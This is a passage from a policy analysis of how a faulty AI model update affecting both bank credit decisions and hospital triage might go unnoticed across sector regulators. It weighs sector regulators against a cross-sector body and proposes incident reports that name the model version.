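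Pooling within medicine could therefore reveal the triage fault, but the bank would not hear about it. A bank examiner might attribute the extra refusals to a weaker economy, while the FDA would receive a few reports of delayed care. Neither would have a reason to ask about document length. An insurer with clients in both sectors might notice a link in its claims, but refused borrowers seldom file claims.

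The developer is the only company connected to both the bank and the hospital, but it may still miss the pattern. The bank may buy the model through a cloud provider and complain there, while the hospital complains to the device maker. If either complaint reaches the developer without a version number or an example, the developer's staff may treat it as a local problem. California's SB 53 would not require the developer to tell the state, since nothing close to a catastrophe has happened.

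Under the EU AI Act, reports about credit scoring and emergency triage could also go to different offices, even though the Act covers many sectors. It lists both as high-risk uses but generally leaves banks to their financial supervisors.

### Sector regulators or a cross-sector body

Sector regulators know how serious an error is in their field. Bank examiners can tell when a pattern of loan refusals may break discrimination law, and FDA reviewers know that missing 5% of cases may be tolerable for a rash but not for a heart attack. Their agencies also already have inspectors and legal powers. A new AI regulator would need years to acquire this knowledge, and banks and hospitals would have one more authority to satisfy.

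A cross-sector body would be better placed to find a common cause of problems that appear in several sectors, and it could cover uses that no existing regulator supervises closely. It could also send a developer one set of questions, where ten agencies might otherwise send similar ones, each with too few staff who understand the answers. Financial authorities have begun to share technical work. In Project Noor, the Bank for International Settlements is developing tools for examining the inside of AI models with authorities from Hong Kong, the UK and Saudi Arabia, according to the Board's June draft. But the project serves only financial supervisors.

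The UK's competition, data protection and communications regulators formed the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum in 2020, and the Financial Conduct Authority joined a year later. The members study new technology together and have run a joint advice service for companies whose products fall under more than one regulator. Each member keeps its own powers, and the forum cannot give orders.

This arrangement costs little and preserves the regulators' expertise, but it would probably miss the faulty update. The UK's medical device regulator is not among the four members, so none of them would have the hospital's reports. Adding it would help only if the regulators also had comparable data. As a simple start, every incident report, in any sector, could name the underlying model and its version. One small team could then search for versions that appear in several sectors and ask the developer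 about them, while bank and medical regulators continued to supervise their own industries.

That team would need the right to get answers from the developer. The UK's regime for critical suppliers is a partial precedent, because three authorities jointly oversee the same four companies. But it covers only services to the financial sector, so Parliament would have to change the law before the team could use similar powers to ask about a hospital.
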